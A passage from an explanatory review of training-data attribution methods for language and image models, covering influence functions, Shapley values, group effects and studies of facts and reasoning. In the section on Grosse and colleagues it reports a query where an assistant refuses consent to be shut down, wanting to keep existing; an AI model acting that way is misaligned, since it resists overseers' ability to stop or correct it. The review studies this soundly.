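The Llama run used only 512 training examples in batches of eight, or 64 steps. The estimates were surprisingly poor for such a short run, given that MAGIC was nearly perfect for a larger model. But the tests differ, since Deng and colleagues removed one example from one step, a much smaller change than removing 1% of the data. Their method also approximates the Hessian and, for language models, tracks only a random selection of the parameters. These shortcuts may cause some of the error that they attribute to the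 straight-line approximation.

### Influence that peaks or changes sign

Even an accurate measure of a document's total influence doesn't show when in training the document mattered. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that networks learn in stages and that the effect of one example on another can change sharply from one stage to the next. They measure these changes by computing Bayesian influence functions at checkpoints throughout training.

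Their prediction comes from a simplified case in which the model is moving from an old solution to a new one, with probability p on one and 1 − p on the other. If the two solutions differ by a in their loss on one example and by b in their loss on another, the covariance between the two losses gains an extra term of p(1 − p)ab. With a and b both equal to 2, this term is 1 when the probability is split equally and 0.36 when one solution has 90% of it. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for examples whose loss differs most between the two solutions. If a and b have opposite signs, the extra term is negative and can reverse the direction of the influence.

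Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. Training on the dog helps with the sparrow at first, since both are animals, and then harms it while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses at each point in training. When they removed an example for only a short period, the effect was largest during the period when its measured influence peaked.

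They then looked at Pythia language models, grouping tokens by their role in the text. One group was tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the passage, such as a surname that follows "Professor" for the second time. The average influence between these tokens began to strengthen after about 128 training steps and peaked at around 30,000. This timing matches earlier findings on when Pythia develops the circuit for this task. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed.

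The evidence for Pythia is that the timings agree, and no model was retrained to test it. Lee, Smith and colleagues intervened in a small language model they trained from scratch. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier. Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and they acknowledge a remaining gap between that and ordinary training.

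If a document's effect changes sign during training, adding up its contributions can hide its separate effects. Suppose a model sees a page twice, and the page lowers the loss on a query by 3 the first time and raises it by 3 the second time. The total of zero is correct for the finished model, but a developer deciding when to use such pages, or a researcher studying how the ability formed, needs both numbers.

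### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these methods while an ability is forming. They trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch, using equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic in the main runs. The arithmetic included worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and traces of computer code. The training data had problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test was 200 problems in that missing order. The larger model eventually solved all 200, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

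MAGIC failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. As the calculation went backwards through the run, its intermediate values grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that growth multiplies a value by more than 10⁵⁰, while the usual 32-bit format can't store anything above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the growth made every score finite, but in two runs the scores' correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17, neither distinguishable from chance. Each correlation is based on 12 retrainings, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

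Increasing the constant that makes AdamW smooth did not solve the problem, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic at all. No setting that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tried produced both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

Short stretches of training worked much better. They restarted from saved checkpoints, trained for a limited number of steps on new text and attributed only those steps. Whether the scores were valid depended heavily on the training recipe:

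| Setting, 86-million-parameter model | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| 25 steps, 512 text blocks per step | 0.97–0.99 |
| 100 steps, 256 blocks per step | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 steps, 256 blocks per step | 0.28 |
| 400 steps, 256 blocks per step | −0.08 |
| 64 blocks per step | 0.08 |
| No smoothing constant | Scores not finite |

The number of steps and the batch size changed together in much of this comparison, so it doesn't show which mattered more. In the larger model, four stretches of 100 steps with 512 blocks each covered the period from before the ability appeared until it was nearly complete. The median correlation was 0.99 in three of them and 0.86 in the one where the model had just begun to solve problems.

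Comparing gradients at the starting checkpoint gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.21 in the six stretches where Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tried it. The scores still looked convincing by eye, because they ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

The good results apply only to short stretches of training. For the larger model, each stretch processed about 26 million tokens, less than 1% of the 3 billion in the main run. The stretches were also separate continuations with their own batch size and learning rate, so their scores describe the model after 100 extra steps, not the finished model. The number of solved problems changed by no more than seven during a stretch. The scores therefore explain small falls in the loss, while most of the jump in ability happened outside the stretches.

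To see which kinds of text mattered over a longer period, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues continued training from the point where the ability first appeared, leaving out one kind of text in each run. Each run made eight passes over the remaining data. The table compares the results with how often each kind of text appeared among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks in the corresponding short stretch. A frequency of 1 is the rate expected by chance.

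| Text left out | Rate among most helpful | Rate among most harmful | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples were essential, but individual worked examples were as likely to rank among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful. The scores show which kinds of text raised or lowered the loss most, and the average score for each kind was close to zero. Worked examples also had the same format as the test. The trained models solved up to 99% of problems in familiar notation but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English, so they probably learned the format, among other things, from the worked examples.

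Attributing one training phase at a time can miss the effect of earlier phases. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pre-trained one small model on web text and another on code, neither of which contained any arithmetic, and then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The web-text model solved 26 problems and the code model solved 130. In both models, the scores within the arithmetic phase agreed almost perfectly with retraining. But they cover only the arithmetic, so they can't attribute anything to the code, which accounted for most of the difference in what the models learned from the same arithmetic.

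### One run or many

All the high correlations for MAGIC come from retraining with the same starting point and the same data order. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer and rescored the same blocks, the new rankings had almost no correlation with the old ones (−0.01 to 0.09). Different blocks stood out from run to run, though they were much the same kinds of text.

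In the two-step example, if chance decides the order, removing the 2 lowers the result by 0.5 in half of the runs and has no effect in the other half. The average reduction is 0.25, which doesn't occur in any run. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore separate two questions. The first is how a specific model would have differed with other data, which has an exact answer once the seed and the order are fixed. The second is what effect the data have on average when someone trains a new model. No attribution method can then remove all the error from a prediction for a single new run, because part of the outcome comes from chance.

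Averaging exact scores over many seeds would answer the second question, but it could take many runs. If the rankings from two runs correlate at 0.09, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that two averages would each need about 40 runs to correlate at 0.8. If the rankings correlate at 0.05, each average would need 76 runs. Each run would also need its own backward pass.

An average over training runs may still hide how data affect the spread of outcomes. Suppose that with some set of documents every run scores 50% on a test, and that without them half of the runs score 100% and half score zero. The average is the same, but the outcome of a run is predictable only with the documents. In 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed "distributional" attribution, which defines influence as how data change the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. The Bayesian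 method of Lee, Smith and colleagues also uses a distribution, but it covers parameters near one checkpoint, so it leaves out the different paths that other runs might have taken.

The choice between these definitions depends on the purpose. An author who wants credit for an existing model needs to know the effect in that run, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs to know the effect over many runs, which may be too small to detect for a single document. The effect of a larger set of text can be easier to detect. In the arithmetic experiment, none of the three runs without worked examples solved any problems, while the three runs without random blocks solved 143, 146 and 155.

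## Single documents, groups of documents and redundancy

Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus demonstrate a skill, and that a model can learn the skill from any 50 of them. Removing one document has no effect because 999 remain, but removing all 1,000 loses the skill. The leave-one-out effects of the 1,000 documents add up to zero, so even measuring them exactly would not show that these documents taught the model anything.

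The influence of one of these documents can be measured in several ways. If having the skill counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, the document's leave-one-out effect is 0. Its effect when added to 49 others is 1, and its equal share of the group's effect is 0.001. A developer who wants a model without the skill would have to delete at least 951 of the documents. Which of these numbers to use depends on the question being asked, so more computing power can't settle the choice.

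### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Data Shapley applies the rule to training data, with the model's performance as the profit. Imagine adding the documents to an empty training set one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the improvement that follows its arrival, averaged over all possible orders. With N documents, and U(S) for the performance of a model trained on the set S, this is

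φ(z) = (1/N) × Σₖ average of [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)]

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and each average covers all the sets S of k documents that leave out z.

In the example, performance improves only when the 50th of the 1,000 documents arrives. Each document is equally likely to be the 50th, so each has a value of one thousandth.

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) favour this rule because it is the only one with all four of these properties: documents with the same effect get equal credit, documents that never make a difference get none, the credits add up to the total, and a document's credit for two test questions together is the sum of its credits for each.

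However, the Shapley value doesn't show how redundant the documents are. The number of documents the model needs to learn the skill varies across the table.

| Documents needed, out of 1,000 | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

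An equal share is a reasonable basis for paying authors, but it doesn't predict what would happen without any one of them.

The result also depends on the weight given to each set size. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) lists two alternatives. Beta Shapley emphasises small sets, while Data Banzhaf uses the Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting power. The standard Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight. Nearly all sets drawn from the other 999 documents contain far more than 49 documents, so each document's Banzhaf value is practically zero.

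Calculating exact Shapley values for ten documents can take 1,024 training runs, one for each possible subset, and each additional document doubles that number. Researchers usually sample random orderings of the documents instead, but this still requires far too many runs for a large language model.

### Credit within one training run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating Shapley values for the documents used at each step of the actual run. They consider how the loss on a query would have changed if the step had used only some of the documents in its batch. A document's in-run value is the sum of its values over all the steps that used it. The values of all the documents add up to the total change in the query's loss over training.

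Even one batch has too many subsets to try, so they approximate the change in loss using gradients and curvature, which gives a simple formula. For document z at a step of size η, the value is

−η ∇L(q)·∇L(z) + (η²/2) ∇L(z)ᵀ H_q G

H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, and G is the sum of the gradients of all documents in the batch. A negative value means the document lowered the loss. TracIn uses the first term, and the second corrects for overlap between documents.

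Suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 0, and the query's loss is ½(1 − θ)². Two identical documents in the batch each move the parameter by 0.5. One of them alone would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, and adding the other lowers it by only 0.125 more, to zero. The first term credits each document with a reduction of 0.5, which adds up to twice the actual fall. The second term subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving each document with 0.25, half the actual fall.

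This correction applies only to documents in the same batch. Copies in later batches get little credit, as with TracIn. Suppose the 1,000 documents in the opening example arrive one per batch, and the model acquires the skill suddenly at the 50th. An exact in-run calculation gives that document all the credit and the other 999 none, although a different shuffle would have put another document in its place. In-run values therefore describe a single training run, while the full Shapley value averages over corpora the developer might have used.

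The calculation takes little compute because, as with the two-sided projection, the software never constructs the full gradients. For each linear layer, it multiplies the dot product of two documents' inputs by the dot product of their output gradients. Using only the first term takes barely longer than ordinary training, and including the second takes about twice as long. The researcher has to choose the queries before training starts or approximate the values later from saved checkpoints. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues used as a stand-in for the Adam optimizer.

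Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 small on the Pile, without its copyrighted parts. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 for texts that were progressively less similar to a Wikipedia passage about a musician, and ranked about 320,000 training passages by their value for each text. For a new story about a different musician, the Wikipedia passage ranked about 142nd on average. A search based on shared words ranked it around 20,900th. They conclude that owners of training data should sometimes receive royalties even when the output doesn't resemble their work. The rank is good evidence that the passage raised the probability the model gave the story more than almost all the others did. But the model might have predicted the story just as well without it, since many other passages also raised that probability.

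In another experiment, the values marked about 16% of the training passages as harmful, meaning they raised the loss on the Pile's validation text. When Wang and colleagues removed them all and retrained the model, it reached a target loss in about 25% fewer steps. This suggests that the values can identify a harmful group of passages, but it doesn't test the value of any single passage.

### Why group effects are not sums

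An influence function scores a group by adding up its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) investigated how wrong this sum can be. The main error is that the formula ignores the curvature that disappears with the removed data, as in the example of the four numbers.

Suppose only 100 documents constrain a certain parameter, and each constrains it equally. With a squared-error loss, removing m of them moves the parameter 100/(100 − m) times as far as the formula estimates. The actual movement is about 1% larger than the estimate when one document is removed, and ten times the estimate when 90 are removed. When all 100 are removed, no remaining document constrains the parameter.

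Koh and colleagues found that summing the influence of individual examples predicted the effect of removing a group from real data much better than they had expected. They trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets, and for each dataset built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, to make the test hard. The summed influence was often much smaller than the actual effect of removal, but it ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99. In a separate test on sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation for each worker's contribution was between 0.77 and 0.86.

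Koh and colleagues also showed that this isn't guaranteed, by constructing groups in synthetic data whose estimated and actual effects had opposite signs. Even when a group consists of copies of a single example, the size of the error depends on how many similar examples remain, so such groups can be ranked wrongly. Koh and colleagues left open whether their good results would extend to neural networks. The fine-tuning experiments by Luo and colleagues are discouraging, since deleting the 1,600 examples with the highest or lowest scores didn't reliably change a language model's behaviour as predicted.

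Later papers try to account for the overlap. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) finds that the common practice of scoring every example once and removing those with the highest scores can miss the most influential group. Recalculating the scores after each removal works better. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, so that two near-duplicates no longer count twice. According to *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a single total for a group can also hide differences between its parts.

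Pairwise terms would help with duplicates but not with the opening example. Removing any two of the 1,000 documents changes nothing, and neither does removing any 950. Even precise measurements of small removals from the full corpus would not show that the skill disappears when 951 are removed. Real learning is usually more gradual, so small removals may have some effect, but that effect could easily be smaller than the random differences between training runs.

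### Images that depend on no single source

The best evidence for redundancy of this kind comes from image generators. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how much a generated image changes when the model is trained without part of the data. They studied diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise.

Retraining a model without each image in turn would take too long, so the researchers built each generator as an ensemble that averages the outputs of separately trained models. Each image is used to train a different combination of these models. With four models, for example, there are six possible pairs, so six images can each have their own. To remove the image used to train models 1 and 2, the researchers switch those models off. Every other image was used to train model 3, model 4 or both, so it still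 contributes to the output. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. If each image is assigned to 10 of 20 models, there are enough combinations for 184,756 images.

Dai and Gifford generated an image, then generated it again from the same random noise with each part of the training data removed in turn. They recorded the largest change any removal caused. If that change is small, the image doesn't depend much on any one part.

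They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They tested removing a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. In every case, the largest change was significantly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. Across the ensembles, it fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew. The fit was good for differences between pixels (R² = 0.85) and weaker for differences in content (R² = 0.59).

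In one example, a model trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose closest match in the training data was a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work changed the generated image considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left that image largely unchanged. Similarity became a less reliable guide to influence as the training set grew.

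Because one image is a smaller share of a larger training set, Dai and Gifford also ran a test that kept the share constant. They divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time. The effect of removal still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. To check that the ensembles weren't responsible, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch and found a similar decline between 256 and 1,024 images. This check covers only small sets of digits, and the result for artists is based on two ensembles. But the same pattern appeared with several measures of similarity and in models that respond to text prompts. Dai and Gifford had already reported the decline in a preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

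Dai and Gifford suggest that the cause is redundancy in the data, with many images carrying the same information. If so, other kinds of model should show the same decline, and removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. Large text corpora are also redundant. Olmo 3's corpus, for example, repeats many documents exactly, and thousands of others contain examples of the same grammar or arithmetic in different words. Ruis and colleagues found that single documents influence a language model's reasoning less than its factual answers, which also fits this explanation.

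The result may not fully carry over to language models. If a corpus states an obscure fact only once, the answer to a question about it depends on that document. Image generators have a similar exception, because large ones produce near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million. The measurement would also work differently for text. A slight change in a model's probabilities usually leaves its most likely answer the same, but if one word changes, everything after it may change too. *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's own account of the research, describes the question as still open for language models. Redundancy is not universal, because a small, fixed number of inserted documents can change a model's behaviour even when the corpus is very large.

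Dai and Gifford's results concern the removal of one image, person or artist at a time. They don't rule out attribution to larger groups.

### Smaller units

A unit can also be too large. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the training text that makes language models produce toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. Matlin and colleagues recount that this had little effect, and that deleting enough documents to reduce toxicity by a third also damaged the model.

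Part of the problem was that documents with high scores often contained many ordinary tokens, such as "the" or punctuation, unrelated to toxicity. A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens has ten toxic ones that score 5 each and 990 others that score −0.05 each, for a total of 0.5. A harmless page whose 1,000 tokens score 0.01 each totals 10, so it would be deleted first.

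Coalson and colleagues made several changes:

1. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones.
2. They selected tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with their neighbours, starting with documents that had many such tokens. They stopped at 2% of the corpus.
3. They kept the selected tokens in the training data but reversed their contribution to the loss, so that training made the model less likely to produce them.

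The table compares this method with two ways of filtering whole documents. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training method | Toxicity, Pythia-160M | Perplexity, Pythia-160M | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Perplexity, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 25.8 | 59.3% | 17.8 |
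| Remove documents with banned words | 39.0% | 25.6 | 42.2% | 17.8 |
| Remove documents a classifier rates toxic | 30.4% | 25.6 | 35.0% | 17.7 |
| IF-GUIDE | 5.4% | 26.8 | 8.5% | 23.0 |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity far more than either filter, though the larger model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues attribute this decline to the small amount of training data and expect the method to do better at larger scale.

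The experiment doesn't establish that tokens are the right unit for attribution, because the scoring and the intervention changed along with the unit. Removing whole documents chosen by a classifier reduced toxicity in Pythia-160M by nearly half, more than deleting the half of the corpus with the highest influence scores did. The classifier had an advantage because it also judged the completions, but the result still suggests that the original influence scores were part of the problem, along with the size of the unit.

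Training a model against certain tokens also differs from leaving them out. Coalson and colleagues chose the penalty because toxic text is redundant, so a model can still learn toxic language from whatever remains after deletion. A successful penalty shows that the chosen text is a good place to intervene, but not that the behaviour came from that text. The same limit applies to the rewritten examples in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

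### Choosing a unit

Matlin and colleagues recommend attributing to the same units of data that a developer will intervene on. For example, a developer who can only include or exclude whole websites needs to know the effect of each website, which may differ from the sum of its pages' scores.

Whether documents are counted separately or grouped by owner can greatly change how much an owner is paid. Suppose one publisher owns 500 of the 1,000 documents in the opening example, and 500 authors own one each. If every document counts separately, the publisher's Shapley values add up to half the credit. If the publisher counts as a single contributor, it earns credit only when fewer than 50 of the authors come before it in the random order. The chance of that is 50 in 501, so its share falls to about 10%. Both calculations use the same rule and the same facts about the model.

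Larger groups have effects that are easier to measure, and there are fewer of them to test. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, treats whole groups, such as artistic styles, as its units. Instead of fully retraining the model for each group, it uses unlearning, a short period of further training meant to suppress what the model learned from that group. But documents in a large group can have opposite effects that cancel out, and the same can happen when averaging over regions of a corpus.

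Removing a large group of documents can also fail to reveal redundancy if the redundant documents are split across groups. If the 1,000 documents come from ten websites with 100 each, removing any one website leaves 900 and changes nothing. Removing a group has an effect only if it contains at least 951 of the documents. The researcher would have to group documents by what the model learns from them, which for a general capability is usually what the attribution was meant to determine.

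## What influence scores show about facts and reasoning

Ranking documents by their influence should give different results for a skill than for a fact, because thousands of pages may each contribute a little to the skill while only a few state the fact. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 examined such rankings for models with billions of parameters. These models were much weaker at mathematics than current ones, and none of the studies retrained a model on altered pre-training data.

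### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse and colleagues ran the same queries on models of different sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. In the completion, the assistant refuses and says it wants to keep existing and learning.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but were at best vaguely related to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. The first was a science-fiction scene in which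 a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues report the same shift for programming, mathematics and role-play, and for influence between languages. They conclude that larger models generalise at a more abstract level. For the shutdown query, that conclusion depends partly on the reader's judgement, because a wish to go on living is a theme that fits many stories and is harder to verify than shared words.

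They also conclude that role-play mainly imitates similar behaviour in the training data and does not come from sophisticated planning. The evidence covers only pre-training, because the scores came from the pre-trained model. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply about being shut down, and the scores can't measure what the fine-tuning data contributed to it.

The scores roughly followed a power law at the top of each ranking. A few sequences scored far above the rest, yet most of the influence came from the many sequences below them. For example, if a sequence's score were proportional to one over the square root of its rank, the first sequence would score 1,000 times as high as the millionth, but the top 100 would account for only about 1% of the total for the first million. Grosse and colleagues take the spread they found as a sign that typical behaviour doesn't come from memorising a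 handful of sequences.

This generalisation depends on word order, which limits how abstract it can be. A training sequence had a significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a page that mentions the first president and then names Washington can score highly, while a page that names him before giving his office scores close to zero. The direction of training partly explains this, since the second page trains the model to predict the office from the name. But a person could learn the fact from either page. The scores also leave out the attention layers, which may matter here.

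### Finding a fact and changing the model

Facts allow a more objective test, because it is possible to check whether a passage states one. Chang and colleagues tested whether a search method finds passages that state a fact, and also whether the passages it finds change the model. For the second question they used what they call the tail-patch test:

1. Start from the final checkpoint and keep the settings used in pre-training.
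2. Take one training step on a single retrieved passage.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the correct answer.
4. Do the same for each of the ten highest-ranked passages, and average the changes over passages and queries.

The queries were 5,415 facts in the form of unfinished sentences, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, completed about a third of such sentences correctly. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two searches that don't use the model. BM25 is a standard search that matches words, and Gecko compares texts using a separate model's representation of their meaning.

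They searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, where labels show which sentences state each fact, and then the whole training corpus of 365 million passages. For the training corpus, another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, 13% of its positive judgements and 11% of its negative ones were wrong. In the table, the rank score is the mean reciprocal rank (higher is better), and the rise in probability is in percentage points.

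| Method | Rank score, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Rank score, training corpus | Rise in probability, training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | | 0.52 | | |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. When searching the training corpus, it ranked such a passage in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's. The sentences TrackStar retrieved from Wikipedia also had more effect than the sentences labelled as stating the fact. The pattern was the same when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts or counted only the highest-ranked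 passage.

The test gives gradient methods an advantage. TrackStar looks for passages whose gradients resemble the query's gradient at the final checkpoint, and the test takes a training step from that same checkpoint. Even with this advantage, the same approach without the curvature correction and the scaling of gradients to equal length often retrieved long, irrelevant passages from the training corpus, and the average rise was only 0.04 points.

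A more serious limitation is that the test measures the effect of one more training step on a passage after pre-training. If the passage taught the model a fact early on, another step may do little, because the answer already has a high probability. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The labelled Wikipedia sentences raised the probability by 0.32 points for facts the model already got right and by 1.10 points for facts it got wrong. A small rise therefore doesn't show that a passage contributed little during pre-training.

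TrackStar gave passages that state the fact a higher rank as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as training progressed. This narrowed the gap between influence and support but didn't close it. Less dependence on overlapping words could explain both this trend and the finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. The text closest in meaning to a factual question usually states the fact, while the text closest to a conversation about being shut down may be a story with a similar theme.

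### Influential text that does not state the fact

Some passages that TrackStar ranked highly are recognisably connected to the answer but do not state it, as in the first four rows of the table. The passage in the last row has no apparent connection to the answer.

| Prompt and answer | Highly ranked passage | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page explaining that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | Same kind of relation |
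| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa | A profile of another Alemayehu, who writes about Ethiopia | A name common in one country |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the native language: Dutch | A record of his birth in Amsterdam | One step of inference |
| "Présent" is in the language: English (wrong) | A web page that repeats "only available in" before a list of languages, including English | A common answer |
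| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | An announcement for a podcast about comics and films | None |

For facts that the corpus mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name in the fact. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make that answer more likely, whatever the question.

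Passages that state a fact were less common in the top ten when the corpus mentioned that fact more than 10,000 times. Some prompts for these facts were ambiguous, but Chang and colleagues also suspect that the model learned the facts early, which would leave only small gradients at the end of training.

They also traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the top passages stated the wrong answer, and many of those answers were defensible, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Far more of the passages shared only a name or part of a name with the prompt or answer. This suggests that the model often guesses from associations, such as between a first name and a country.

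### Questions that need a calculation

Ruis and colleagues designed their study to distinguish two ways a model might answer a mathematics question. If the model retrieves the answer, each answer should depend heavily on a few documents that contain the required steps. If it applies a general method, many documents should each have a small influence, and mostly the same documents should help with every question of that type.

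The study used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each one 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came only from types of problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time. The smaller model got two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and questions about the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions, plus linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The completion was the model's full worked solution.

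Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents for their influence on the model's answer to each question, then correlated the scores for pairs of questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. Documents that made the worked solution to one slope question more probable therefore tended to do the same for other slope questions.

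They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, using a larger language model to search and checking its results by hand. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year a university library opened, which may explain its lower figure. For the reasoning questions, they also counted an answer if its steps appeared in separate documents, but they found only two answers with the smaller model and none with the larger.

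The top documents for slope questions often explained the method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One example was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. A page of practice problems on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

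Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the total loss on the completion so that they could compare long solutions with short answers. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from one reasoning question to another. Both differences were larger for the 35-billion-parameter model.

However, for the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. We would expect the opposite if the model reasoned with a broad, general method. Ruis and colleagues suggest this could be because a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they warn that the result could be noise. For the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the question.

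Code was also over-represented among the top documents for reasoning questions. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 as in the training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. Further down the rankings, other code was about twice as common as expected. But code was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the solutions less probable, and among the top documents for questions that required no reasoning. Code affects how well a model predicts this sort of text, but the scores don't show that it improves reasoning.

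### From scores to procedures

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedural knowledge from documents that carry out similar reasoning, although they present their results as evidence and not as proof. If they are right, developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates a range of methods and wouldn't need to cover every case. The argument depends on several premises:

- The models would have been worse at these questions without the high-scoring documents.
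- The sample includes the kinds of documents that matter most.
- Scores correlate between questions because the questions require the same procedure.
- Documents containing the answers would have high scores if the models were retrieving them.
- Making a worked solution more probable also makes a correct answer more likely.

The correlations might instead come from shared wording and format. Two slope solutions that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair had a correlation of 0.55. Both solutions in that pair used the same formula and reached the same answer, but one had fewer line breaks, which don't affect how a slope is calculated.

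To test this explanation, Ruis and colleagues added control questions that look like reasoning questions but contain their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" With the smaller model, the scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope questions. For each type of question, they also counted the pairs whose scores were more strongly correlated with each other than any question of that type was with a question of another kind.

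| Model and type of question | Pairs above that level, out of 190 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, arithmetic | 84 | 0.96 |
| 7 billion parameters, slopes | 120 | 0.88 |
| 35 billion parameters, slopes | 138 | 0.96 |
| 35 billion parameters, linear equations | 34 | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarity mainly explains the correlations for linear equations, but they believe that procedure explains most of the rest. The controls make it unlikely that similar questions alone are responsible, but they don't rule out superficially similar solutions, because the answers to the control questions contain no worked calculation. A better control would keep the layout of the solution and change the procedure, or keep the procedure and change the wording. Statistical significance doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either, because with 5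 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly significant.

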